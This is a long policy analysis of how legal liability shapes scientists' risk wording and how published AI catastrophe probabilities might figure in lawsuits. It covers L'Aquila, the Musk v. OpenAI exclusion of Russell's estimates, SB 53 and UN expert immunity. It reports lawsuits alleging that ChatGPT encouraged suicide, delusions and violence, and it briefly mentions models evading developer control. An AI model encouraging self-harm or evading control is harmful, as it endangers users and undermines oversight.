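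These percentages reflect opinions about scientists in general. A researcher could believe that colleagues had stopped advising the government while still advising it herself. Scientists' availability to advise also doesn't show how clearly bulletins are worded, because when one scientist stops advising, someone else writes the bulletin and may write more or less clearly.

Only 16.4 per cent of the people on the GNGTS list replied, and the response rate at INGV is unknown because the institute's own staff sent the invitations. Tipaldo and colleagues acknowledged that they could not judge how representative their sample was. People angry about the trial had more reason to reply, but the respondents were not all outraged. In fact, 58.9 per cent rejected the then-popular comparison of the trial with the Church's trial of Galileo.

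The survey question closest to the content of advice asked what scientists should do if politicians consult them during a swarm of earthquakes. At INGV, 73.2 per cent said scientists should provide only technical evaluations, compared with 58.6 per cent of the GNGTS group. At INGV, 38 per cent thought researchers should also give an opinion on how to manage the risk, compared with 67.4 per cent of the GNGTS group. The INGV researchers, who were closer to the defendants, therefore favoured a narrower role, as would be expected if the trial had frightened them. But nobody had asked them the same questions before the verdict, so the difference may predate the trial. A narrower role also doesn't necessarily make language vaguer, since a scientist who gives only technical evaluations may use more numbers than before.

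Earthquake scientists were cautious about prediction before there were any convictions. *The L'Aquila Quake Decision and the Stigma Against Science* (Risk Management, 2013) reports that researchers at University College London had already found that these scientists regarded prediction as highly stigmatised. Advocates of radon-based earthquake prediction, such as Giuliani, had given them professional reasons to avoid sounding like forecasters.

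By October 2013 the case was significantly affecting how scientists dealt with the authorities, according to Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake*. EARTH Magazine's *Be prepared* quotes a view that the Italian case was an "outlier" and that researchers in the United States are unlikely to face such legal action. If so, American bulletins would make a useful comparison with Italian ones. A change in Italian wording after October 2012, with no matching change in America, would have been much better evidence than an opinion poll, but Tipaldo and colleagues did not examine bulletins from either country.

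### Climate scientists and the fear of crying wolf

Climate scientists are also accused of exaggerating to win attention and funding, but *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) argued that they more often understate their predictions, a tendency it called "erring on the side of least drama". The paper reviewed published comparisons between the IPCC's projections and what later happened. In its 2001 report, for example, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Temperature projections held up fairly well, however, and the IPCC's first report had overestimated warming.

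They also drew on interviews with ozone and ice-sheet scientists. Ozone scientists' attitudes were shaped in part by an episode that began in February 1992, when NASA warned that a major ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry behind the warning was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. A *Washington Times* editorial accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said it would not put out another press release "until we have a complete story to tell".

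Jonathan Shanklin, one of the scientists who discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, told the interviewers that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than the figures in the IPCC's reports. The liability hypothesis predicts this kind of gap between private belief and published text, but Shanklin attributed it to the need to protect credibility. Brysse and colleagues do not list legal liability among the causes. They accept that attacks from climate sceptics may have made some authors more careful, but doubt that this explains the whole pattern, because the IPCC draws its authors from many countries and the pattern began before some of the best-known attacks.

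Brysse and colleagues favor the explanation that scientists prize restraint and distrust anything that provokes emotion, so they demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a dull one. Their best example is the debate in the 1980s and 1990s over whether a giant meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs. No industry had a stake in the answer, yet some geologists resisted the idea partly because it seemed too spectacular. If this explanation is right, an AI panel would remain cautious in many ways even with complete immunity from lawsuits.

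Climate scientists at the blog RealClimate (2019) were unconvinced, arguing that the usual examples show a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. The IPCC's treatment of the ice sheets in 2007 fits that description. Its authors knew that existing models did not capture how fast the ice was moving, so they did not forecast changes in the flow. They published a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres of sea level rise by 2100, with a caveat. Some individual scientists soon produced estimates as high as two metres.

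The projection contained numbers and a fairly narrow range, so a count of vague words would have rated it as clear. It was low because it omitted the part that could not be calculated. A study of the fear of liability therefore has to measure understatement as well as vagueness.

Scientific norms and fear of prosecution can also conflict. Scientists penalize colleagues who raise false alarms, while the criminal cases in Italy, Chile and Spain all followed late or missing warnings. A seismologist afraid of both penalties might choose wording that could be read as a warning or a reassurance, such as Boschi's "improbable".

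### Why clinicians avoid percentages

Psychiatrists and psychologists often have to tell a court or a hospital how likely a patient is to become violent, but most have been reluctant to give a numerical probability. In a survey of 55 such clinicians, only one said he gave one, and the participants offered nine reasons for not doing so.

According to Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, a primary reason clinicians avoided specific numbers was a belief that research did not support them. The paper also reports that lay people have trouble interpreting percentages, and that clinicians and courts seem to prefer categories. A clinician might choose "high risk" over "26 per cent" because she expects the judge to understand it better.

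Some also think a probability is the wrong thing to communicate. Heilbrun's *Expert Approaches to Communicating Violence Risk* reports a survey in which 71 experts rated six ways of describing a patient's risk. They most valued a description that identified the patient's risk factors and specified how to reduce them. This preference is reasonable, because a hospital can act if it learns that a patient becomes dangerous when he stops his medication, but staff can't tell from a percentage alone what to change. An AI panel could make the same argument for describing how a catastrophe might happen instead of estimating its probability.

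All of this evidence relies on people's own reports of their motives. "The research does not support it" is a more respectable answer than "I am afraid of being sued", and some clinicians may not know which reason motivated them. But the surveys provide no positive evidence that legal fear was the main cause.

### Radiologists: what they fear, do and write

The data are better for radiology, because radiologists write thousands of reports and face a well-known risk of lawsuits. *Does Litigation Influence Medical Practice?* (Elmore, Taplin and colleagues, 2005) surveyed 124 American radiologists who read mammograms. About half had faced a malpractice claim, and 76 per cent were concerned about the effect of malpractice suits on mammography, according to the summary *Concerns about medical malpractice suits may lead to more diagnostic mammograms*. More than half said their concern had moderately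 or greatly increased how often they recommended a biopsy. According to a press release from RSNA, a radiologists' society, 72 per cent said the same of further scans.

Elmore and colleagues then compared the radiologists' concern with how often they recalled patients for more tests, and found no significant association. Carl D'Orsi, one of the researchers, suggested in AuntMinnie's *Part II* that nearly everyone was so worried that there was little variation to study. This is plausible, but 24 per cent of the respondents, about 30 radiologists, had not expressed concern. With so small a group, the researchers could have missed a modest effect.

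The radiologists also believed that malpractice fears influenced their colleagues more than themselves. The Italian seismologists may likewise have overestimated the effect on others when they reported that the L'Aquila ruling had made scientists withdraw.

Radiologists also greatly overestimated their risk of being sued. In 2002 their median estimate of the chance of a lawsuit within five years was 41 per cent, but only 8 per cent had reported a claim in the previous five years, according to DOTmed's *Radiologists Overestimate Their Overall Risk of Malpractice Lawsuits in Breast Imaging*. By 2006 the figures were 35 and 10 per cent. Giving government advisers immunity may therefore change little unless the government also corrects their beliefs about the law.

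When fear of lawsuits changes medical decisions, it often makes doctors more alarmed. *Why clinicians overtest*, a review of 65 articles, includes several studies in which doctors who worried more about litigation ordered more scans, and others that found malpractice was not a major factor. It also describes pathologists who needed less evidence to call a tumour malignant when they were concerned about lawsuits. Missed breast cancers have been a leading cause of malpractice suits, so a radiologist who wants to avoid being sued has more reason to exaggerate a risk than to understate it.

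The most direct evidence about wording comes from *Sonographers’ perspectives towards the increase in medico-legal litigation* (Watkin-Bennett and White, 2026), a study based on interviews with six people who perform ultrasound scans for Britain's National Health Service. All six said that fear of litigation affected their work, and many felt compelled to write ambiguously. One said that without the legal threat "I would be more decisive". But Watkin-Bennett recruited them through her own social media accounts for a study about litigation, so people with strong feelings about it were more likely to volunteer. The interviews show that some professionals believe they hedge for legal reasons, but not how common this is or whether their reports would have been clearer without the fear.

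Callen and colleagues used software to find terms of uncertainty in radiology reports from one institution. According to Health Imaging, reports containing such terms were significantly longer. The researchers compared types of scan, specialities, patients and radiologists, but not how much radiologists feared liability, so the study did not test whether that fear makes wording vaguer.

*Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* lists fear of legal trouble as one cause of hedging, along with real uncertainty, complex cases and a wish to soften bad news. Radiologists expressed more confidence after training in how to write reports. Training does not change malpractice law, so some of their earlier hedging was probably habit.

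Hedging may also fail to protect the people who use it. McCoubrie (2026), in *The rules of actionable reporting*, writes that defensive hedging does not protect radiologists from liability, although he relies on a single article of malpractice advice. He adds that most claims over failed communication arise because a report did not stress that a finding was urgent or unexpected. Hedged wording also did not protect Japan's health ministry from liability when it said that radish sprouts could not be ruled out as the source of an outbreak.

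### A study that could settle it

These studies cover doctors, seismologists and climate scientists, not AI assessors or the staff of AI companies. Applying their findings to an AI panel requires some guesswork, particularly because a panel publishes one report a year, while a radiologist may write dozens in a day.

A good test would use a change in the law. For example, one country might grant its volcano observatories immunity for forecasts made in good faith, while a neighbouring country does not. Researchers could collect bulletins from both countries for several years before and after the change. People who do not know each bulletin's date or origin would then record whether it gives a probability, how wide any range is and how many qualifiers it contains.

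In the country with the new law, the share of bulletins that give a probability might rise from 30 to 45 per cent. In the other country it might rise from 32 to 40 per cent, perhaps because forecasting improved everywhere. The estimated effect of immunity is then 15 minus 8, or 7 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if the share would have risen by the same amount in both countries without the law. To limit the influence of differences in the underlying science, the researchers should compare bulletins about similar conditions, such as days with similar numbers of volcanic earthquakes.

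Immunity laws often follow a disaster or a notorious trial, which could itself change how scientists word risk statements. The best comparison would be a neighbouring country whose scientists followed the same case but whose legislature passed no immunity law. The researchers should also survey the forecasters, because the law can affect their wording only if they know about it. The survey in *Perspectives of Emergency Clinicians About Medical Errors Resulting in Patient Harm* is a useful model because it had separate questions about fear of harming a patient and fear of being sued.

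A randomised experiment would be quicker. Researchers could give scientists the same data, tell half of them that they have immunity and the rest that they do not, and ask each for a private estimate and then a public statement. The private estimates would show how much of the vagueness came from real uncertainty. Putting some participants in groups would test the effect of consensus drafting. The experiment would need about 160 scientists with immunity and 160 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 45 per cent in the share who publish a number. Because the legal threat would be hypothetical, a weak result would not rule out a stronger effect on people who could really be prosecuted.

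Clearer language is useful only if it is accurate. MIT's *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists' diagnostic reports* describes a way its researchers developed to test whether radiologists' use of words such as "possible" and "likely" matches what patients turn out to have. After a change in malpractice law, the test could show whether reports had become more informative or just more confident. It would not work for statements about AI catastrophes, because these events are too rare to compare the wording with outcomes.

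An AI panel could collect its members' private estimates before drafting begins, so that researchers could later compare them with the published text. The estimates would have to be anonymous, or the risk of a subpoena would give members another reason to be vague.

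## Published AI risk estimates in claims against developers

In March 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that jurors could not hear an expert repeat other people's estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. The case concerned OpenAI's change from a non-profit into a for-profit company, and nobody in it claimed that AI had injured them. People who do sue AI developers over injuries and deaths have relied mostly on what the company knew about its own product and users, rather than on estimates of global risk.

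### Stuart Russell's percentages

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused it of breaching its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. His lawyers hired Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, to explain what was at stake. Russell offered four opinions: that AI is a transformative technology, that it carries substantial risks unless researchers learn to control it, that companies have strong incentives to press on despite those risks, and that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them adequately.

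OpenAI asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude Stuart Russell. Its lawyers called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "speculative" and "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. At a hearing on 13 March, one of the lawyers said Russell had put the risk to humanity at 1 to 3 per cent a year over ten years, Local News Matters reported. The lawyer argued that the estimate had no scientific basis and might make jurors fear for themselves and their families.

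If the yearly risk stays constant, a 1 per cent risk each year adds up to about 10 per cent over the decade, and a 3 per cent risk to about 26 per cent. A claimant's lawyer would probably prefer to describe the risk as "up to one in four".

Russell may not have meant the figure as his own. Musk's lawyers told the judge that Russell did not adopt the probabilities in his report and had cited industry leaders' estimates only to support his view that the risk exists. When OpenAI's side questioned him under oath in December 2025, he said, "I can't say where the other widely quoted risk estimates come from," as quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. He mentioned the economist Daron Acemoglu's 25 per cent, which he took to be a best guess.

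Russell's argument did not depend on a precise figure. He thought people would accept a risk of extinction closer to 1 in 100 million a year. A risk of 1 per cent a year is a million times higher, so even if that estimate were a thousand times too high, the real risk would still be far above 1 in 100 million. But this reasoning works only if the experts' guesses have some connection to the real risk, and Russell could not say how they had arrived at them.

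### Why the judge kept the figures out

Gonzalez Rogers gave her written reasons on 25 March 2026 in *Pretrial Order No. 2* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She rejected OpenAI's argument that Russell's evidence was irrelevant. Russell had not examined OpenAI's safety practices, but she thought his opinions could still help jurors decide whether the company had broken its commitments to Musk. She admitted the first three opinions.

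She excluded the fourth because an expert may not act as "a conduit or transmitter" for hearsay, and Russell was passing on probabilities that he had not adopted. She also found under Rule 403 that, to the extent his opinion relied on "unsupported assertions of such probabilities", its danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value as evidence.

OpenAI had also called the opinion unreliable, but the judge did not hold that a probability of catastrophe can never be reliable. She left open whether a court could admit an estimate from an expert who had worked it out and could defend the method. That expert would still have to satisfy *Daubert*.

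Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, understood the order to bar only numbers, and prepared a slide that mentioned the risk of a catastrophic event. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that on 30 April the judge told him Russell could not discuss catastrophe or extinction at all. This time her reason was closer to relevance, since the trial was about a charitable trust and she did not want it sidetracked. According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), she added that a federal court might one day hold a trial on whether AI had damaged humanity. The hearsay objection would still apply in such a trial, even though the objection about scope would not.

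Molo complained that it was ironic for a company that presents itself as concerned with safety to keep this risk from the jury. He had a point, because how seriously OpenAI's founders took the danger is relevant to what they promised one another, but their own e-mails and testimony were better evidence of that than Russell's views. Musk, the claimant, had already told the jurors that AI "could also kill everyone", so they did hear the warning, though not from Russell.

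Russell testified in early May about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who develop psychosis, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). He was Musk's only expert on AI. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* noted that his testimony did not by itself show that OpenAI had broken a particular founding commitment. The exclusion made no difference to the outcome, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted that finding and dismissed his claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk said he would appeal.

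The March order also matters to official bodies because Gonzalez Rogers excluded documents from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI wanted jurors to learn that neither had objected to its restructuring. One reason she kept the documents out was that nobody from either office would be in court for Musk's lawyers to question. She did allow testimony about a magazine article by two former OpenAI directors, because they had written it themselves and had answered questions about it.

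An assessment panel's estimate would likewise be stronger evidence if a member explained it in court. Members of the UN's AI panel would probably need the UN's permission to testify. The immunity that protects them from being sued could therefore make their estimate harder to use against a developer.

### What an estimate can and can't prove

If someone used an AI model to design a pathogen and relatives of those it killed sued the developer for negligence, a published risk estimate would help the relatives most in proving what the developer knew.

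A chapter on AI-designed pathogens would help the relatives more than a headline figure such as "5 per cent chance of catastrophe", because that figure could refer to pathogens, cyberattacks or something else.

An estimate could also support punitive damages. California allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes conscious disregard for other people's safety. When the defendant is a company, an officer, director or senior manager must generally have had that state of mind. A company would have serious difficulty defending against such a claim if its chief executive had publicly repeated a panel's figure and then cancelled a safeguard to save money.

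The relatives would still need logs, test results and experts to show that the developer's model helped to make the pathogen, that its design was defective, and which precaution would have prevented the attack.

### What the chatbot suits rely on

The parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son had killed himself that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to their complaint, which relied on the company's own records, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence.

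Those scores are also probabilities, but they concern one boy on particular days. TEPCO's internal tsunami calculation was similarly more damaging to its executives than the public forecast. The parents later also alleged that OpenAI had weakened its published rules on how ChatGPT should respond to users who talk about suicide.

OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. It says that he was at risk before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than a hundred times. A reliable estimate of how many users such systems harm would not settle the dispute, because the jury has to decide what happened to him.

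A San Francisco court is now handling Raine's case together with 11 others, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The motion to combine the cases described eight, five of which concern deaths. Four of the eight rely on negligence per se, under which breaking a safety law can count as carelessness. They cite California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and one also cites the law on manslaughter. These claimants therefore need to prove what ChatGPT wrote to a particular person, and general warnings about AI do little to help them prove it.

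In another pair of suits, the relatives of Stein-Erik Soelberg and of his mother, Suzanne Adams, blame ChatGPT for feeding the delusions that led him to kill her and then himself. OpenAI argued that his estate's federal suit should not continue alongside her estate's suit in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed in April 2026, as Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported. He reasoned that whether the chatbot caused her death by encouraging harm to others is a different question from whether it caused his by encouraging self-harm. A worldwide risk estimate will do little to prove causation if causation can differ between two deaths in the same house.

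OpenAI relies on the distinction between general and specific knowledge to defend itself when a user has attacked strangers. A woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT encouraged it. The company answers that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A published finding that chatbots sometimes encourage violence would weaken any claim that such attacks are unforeseeable in general, but it would not show that OpenAI had reason to suspect this man.

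That argument is harder to make about the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. OpenAI has acknowledged that it banned the attacker's account months earlier and did not alert the police at the time. It has asked for the Californian suits over the shooting to be dismissed on a different ground, arguing that any case belongs in British Columbia, according to Proctor (2026), *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

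The rulings in the suits against OpenAI have mostly concerned where and how the cases will proceed. In May 2025, a Florida judge went further in a mother's suit against the companion chatbot company Character.AI, allowing product liability claims about the app's design but not about the ideas it expressed. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided those claims.

### A panel's number, a system card and an executive's remark

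Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what risks they found. Claimants can use the card as the company's own statement, so the hearsay rule does not exclude it. OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o discussed the risk that users would come to rely on the model emotionally. Adam Raine died eight months later, after using that model. A passage like this is better evidence that a company knew of a kind of harm than any panel's forecast, because it names the product and comes from the people who built it.

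A published risk estimate can also help the defence. A company that looked for a danger, measured it and reported it appears more careful than one that never looked. If its test found little risk, the company also has an honest reason for having gone ahead. Whether that reason persuades a jury will depend on how good the test was.

The date of an estimate also matters. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The figure came too late to be evidence of what the company knew while Adam was alive, just as IARC's classification came too late for Edwin Hardeman's claim over Roundup, but it could count heavily in a suit over a later death.

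Executives' remarks are less guarded than system cards. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI at 25 per cent. In a suit against Anthropic, a lawyer could offer the remark against the company without an expert, so the hearsay objection that succeeded against Russell's figures would probably fail. The judge could still exclude the remark as unfairly prejudicial. Anthropic's lawyers would point out that Amodei did not specify an outcome or a period, and that he was talking about the whole world rather than Anthropic's model, Claude.

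If someone sued OpenAI, Amodei's 25 per cent estimate would be a competitor's opinion. It could show that OpenAI had heard the warning, but it would be hearsay as proof of how great the danger was. The claimant would do better with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Both Russell and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed that statement, though it gives no probability.

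A panel's estimate would have the advantage of independence, because a panel has no stake in the case. Jurors may suspect an executive of hype and a claimant's expert of saying what he is paid to say (Russell charged $5,000 an hour). But claimants usually lack evidence of what a developer knew about its own model, and they may hardly need an official number to show that the developer had heard of the danger. By September 2026, odds of 10 or 20 per cent were so widely known that Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic about them.

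### When a precaution pays

A probability estimate would matter most in deciding how much a reasonable developer should spend on safety. Learned Hand's formula, which the students in the Duluth bridge experiment applied, weighs the cost of a precaution against the expected loss it would prevent.

Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that does $5 trillion of damage. If the chance of the disaster without it is *P*, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of *P* × $2.5 trillion. It pays for itself if *P* is above $2 billion ÷ $2.5 trillion, which is 0.08 per cent, or 1 in 1,250.

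| Chance of the disaster | Expected loss prevented | Does a $2 billion safeguard pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $250 million | No |
| 0.08% | $2 billion | Breaks even |
| 1% | $25 billion | Yes |
| 5% | $125 billion | Yes |

If an expert testified that the chance was between 0.01 and 5 per cent, each side could use the estimate. The developer would argue that the safeguard might waste $1.75 billion, and the claimant would argue that it might save more than sixty times its cost.

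An economist would rightly object that a wide range still has an average. If 0.01 and 5 per cent are equally likely to be right, the average is about 2.5 per cent, some thirty times the break-even point, so a prudent company would pay. But the average depends on how much weight each end deserves. A panel that published only the two ends would leave the weighting to the parties' experts, who would disagree.

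A higher range would not necessarily settle the question, because the panel's figure covers every developer. Suppose the panel put the worldwide chance at 1 to 10 per cent, well above the break-even point of 0.08 per cent, and one company's models accounted for a hundredth of that risk. The company's share would be 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, a range that again includes the break-even point. The result depends just as much on how well the safeguard works. If it removed a tenth of the risk instead of half, the break-even point would rise to 0.4 per cent.

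When the evidence is this uncertain, the side with the burden of proof tends to lose. In an ordinary negligence claim, that is the injured person. In a Californian design-defect claim, however, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The same vague estimate could therefore help a developer in one claim and hurt it in another, even within a single lawsuit. Judges seldom instruct jurors to apply Hand's formula, and usually ask them what a reasonable person would have done.

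### Laws on disclosure and defective products

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and to summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

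SB 53 does not require developers to give a probability. But a company that reports a catastrophic risk under the law's definition has accepted, at least for the purposes of that law, that the risk is foreseeable. A claimant's lawyer would quote the report in a negligence suit. The company would reply that it had used a statutory label and had not conceded anything about the accident in question.

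SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The rule could discourage developers from publishing numerical estimates, because investigators can compare "we put the risk at 0.1 per cent" with the company's internal files, whereas "we consider the risk acceptable" is much harder to show to be false. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with the 15 days California usually allows.

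European law makes the developer's knowledge less important. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

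A panel's report could weaken one of the company's defences. In most member states, a producer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge when it sold the product. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whether or not the company knew of it. The company would struggle to argue that a defect was undiscoverable if a public UN report had described the danger specifically enough to match it, but an estimate of the chance of a global catastrophe would not be that specific.

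### Whether liability can reach a catastrophe

Scholars disagree about how much claims against developers could do to prevent the worst outcomes. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024), in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, concluded that existing law exposes careless developers to considerable liability, but that it is very uncertain how courts would apply it. Liability works less well for harm so large that no company could pay for it. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the threat of a lawsuit deters too little when a business could cause more damage than the business is worth.

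The $2 billion safeguard illustrates his point. A company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, even if a disaster costs everyone else $5 trillion. The safeguard therefore pays for the company only if the chance of disaster is above 0.4 per cent. If the chance is between 0.08 and 0.4 per cent, the safeguard is worth its cost to society but not to the company's shareholders. Shavell's analysis favours safety regulation in such cases, since a regulator can act before anyone is hurt.

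In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes holding developers liable without proof of carelessness and requiring them to carry insurance. He would also have courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents, to make the company pay for the catastrophe it risked. If an accident did $10 million of damage and had a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a $5 trillion disaster, the extra award would be $50 million. This would give developers a reason to prevent disasters that courts could not deal with afterwards.

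Weil's proposal answers Shavell's objection in theory, but it depends heavily on a number that nobody can check. If the chance was 1 in 10,000, the award would be $500 million, or fifty times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional, so the higher estimate could also make the award unlawful. An expert would have to defend one figure or the other under cross-examination, and Russell, after almost fifty years in the field, had been unwilling to adopt a probability as his own.

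## What an official catastrophe probability would mean for panels and member states

If the UN's AI panel published a probability of catastrophe, its forty members would face little risk of a successful lawsuit, because a 1946 treaty protects them from legal process over their official statements. The governments that received the estimate would be more exposed to legal claims. The European Court of Human Rights has held states responsible for deaths after officials disregarded expert warnings.

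### The immunity of "experts on mission"

Under the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, people who carry out a task for the UN without joining its staff are "experts on mission". Section 22 gives them immunity from legal process "of every kind" for what they say, write or do in the course of that task, and the immunity continues after the task ends. It also makes their papers inviolable, which would help a panel whose opponents demanded its drafts.

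The International Court of Justice has twice explained the immunity of experts on UN missions. Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian, was a member of a UN human rights body that asked him in 1985 for a report on young people's rights. When he did not appear in Geneva to present it, Romania's diplomats said he had suffered a heart attack. Mazilu later complained of strong pressure on him and his family. In *Applicability of Article VI, Section 22, of the Convention* (1989), the court held that section 22 covered him because of the nature of his mission, regardless of whether he had a contract, drew a salary or travelled. Experts can also rely on the immunity against their own governments, unless the government has entered a reservation to the treaty.

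Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian jurist, needed his UN immunity when he was sued for defamation. In 1995, while he was the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, he gave a magazine interview about litigation in Malaysia. Two companies sued him, other claimants followed, and the claims reached about US$112 million. The Secretary-General certified that Cumaraswamy had spoken in the course of his mission. A judge in Kuala Lumpur called the certification merely "an opinion" and ordered him to pay costs and file a defence within 14 days.

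In *Difference Relating to Immunity from Legal Process of a Special Rapporteur* (1999), the International Court of Justice found by fourteen votes to one that the rapporteur, Cumaraswamy, was immune. National courts must decide immunity before anything else, and may set aside the Secretary-General's finding only for "the most compelling reasons". Cumaraswamy did not have to pay the costs that Malaysian courts had imposed on him.

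The judges declined to consider whether Cumaraswamy's assessment was right. Members of a risk panel would therefore not have to show that their estimate of 5 per cent was correct, or even reasonable, for a court to dismiss a claim against them. But the opinion came more than two years after the UN first asked Malaysia to respect Cumaraswamy's immunity.

Panel members' immunity exists for the UN's benefit, and the Secretary-General must waive it if he or she thinks that the immunity would impede justice and that waiving it would not harm the organisation. A prosecutor who wanted to put panel members on trial, as in L'Aquila, would first have to persuade the Secretary-General. António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would decide whether to waive immunity in a case over the panel's first comprehensive report.

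People harmed by a false reassurance would have few options. The International Court of Justice has said that the UN may have to pay for damage its agents cause, but that such claims belong in the UN's own settlement procedures, not in national courts. After its peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, the UN refused to consider the victims' claims, and an American appeals court upheld its immunity in *Georges v. United Nations* (2016).

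### Which authors the immunity covers

The resolution that created the AI panel, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), does not mention immunity. It places the panel "within the United Nations", bars UN employees from membership, and has members serve "in their personal capacity". In Mazilu's case, the judges noted that the UN treats members of such committees as experts on mission when they serve in a personal capacity and not for a state. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* describes the seats as unpaid, but pay does not matter under the Mazilu opinion. The panel's members almost certainly qualify as experts on mission, although no court has ruled on this panel.

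The United States and Mexico entered reservations to the treaty's article on experts, and the panel has two American members and one Mexican. Neither reservation takes away the immunity for official statements. The American one preserves the power to remove foreigners who abuse their right of residence, and Mexico's limits the protection of documents to official papers.

It is less clear which statements count as official. Cumaraswamy's interview counted, partly because the magazine identified him by his UN role and rapporteurs commonly speak to the press. Yoshua Bengio's remarks at the panel's launch would probably count for similar reasons, but a lecture about his own research might not. The panel may "consult informally with external experts", who would probably have no immunity unless the UN gave them their own mission. A forecaster who supplied an estimate could therefore be easier to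 sue than the panel members who published it.

The immunity does not protect the panel from political action either. At a review in the session that begins in September 2027, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel. A government could also sanction individual members, as the United States sanctioned Francesca Albanese.

The *International AI Safety Report* is not based on a treaty. The British AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila run its secretariat, and the Crown owns the copyright, but this doesn't make the writers UN experts. Britain could claim state immunity in a foreign court, and its civil servants could probably rely on it too, but an independent academic would have a weaker argument. Bengio and colleagues state that the chair "has ultimate responsibility" for the report, so a claimant would probably sue Bengio first.

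Bengio sits on both bodies, as do Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who are UN panel members and senior advisers to the Safety Report. If both reports gave the same 5 per cent estimate, all three would have immunity for only one report.

Ordinary law still gives the Safety Report's authors considerable protection. Under *Caparo Industries v. Dickman* (1990), English courts generally reject a claim for financial loss from a careless statement unless the author knew it would reach the claimant for a particular purpose. A report written for the whole world rarely meets that test. Defendants must pay lawyers even when they win, but the British government could solve much of this problem by promising in writing to cover the authors' legal costs.

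### The panel's disclaimer, clause by clause

The UN panel's 2026 report carries a disclaimer that treats the UN, governments and members differently. It first makes the panel "responsible for the content and publication of the report". This wording distances UN officials from the findings, although the UN holds the copyright. It probably has little legal effect, because the panel is unlikely to have a legal personality separate from the UN's.

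The disclaimer then describes the members as serving in their personal capacities, not as representatives of any government. Governments benefit most from this, since a claimant cannot argue that China accepted a probability just because two Chinese scientists helped write it.

According to the disclaimer, the panel had "full discretion" over the content. That counters an accusation that UN officials or donors rewrote the report, and it would give the text more weight as evidence. It also means members could not blame anyone else for a probability in the report.

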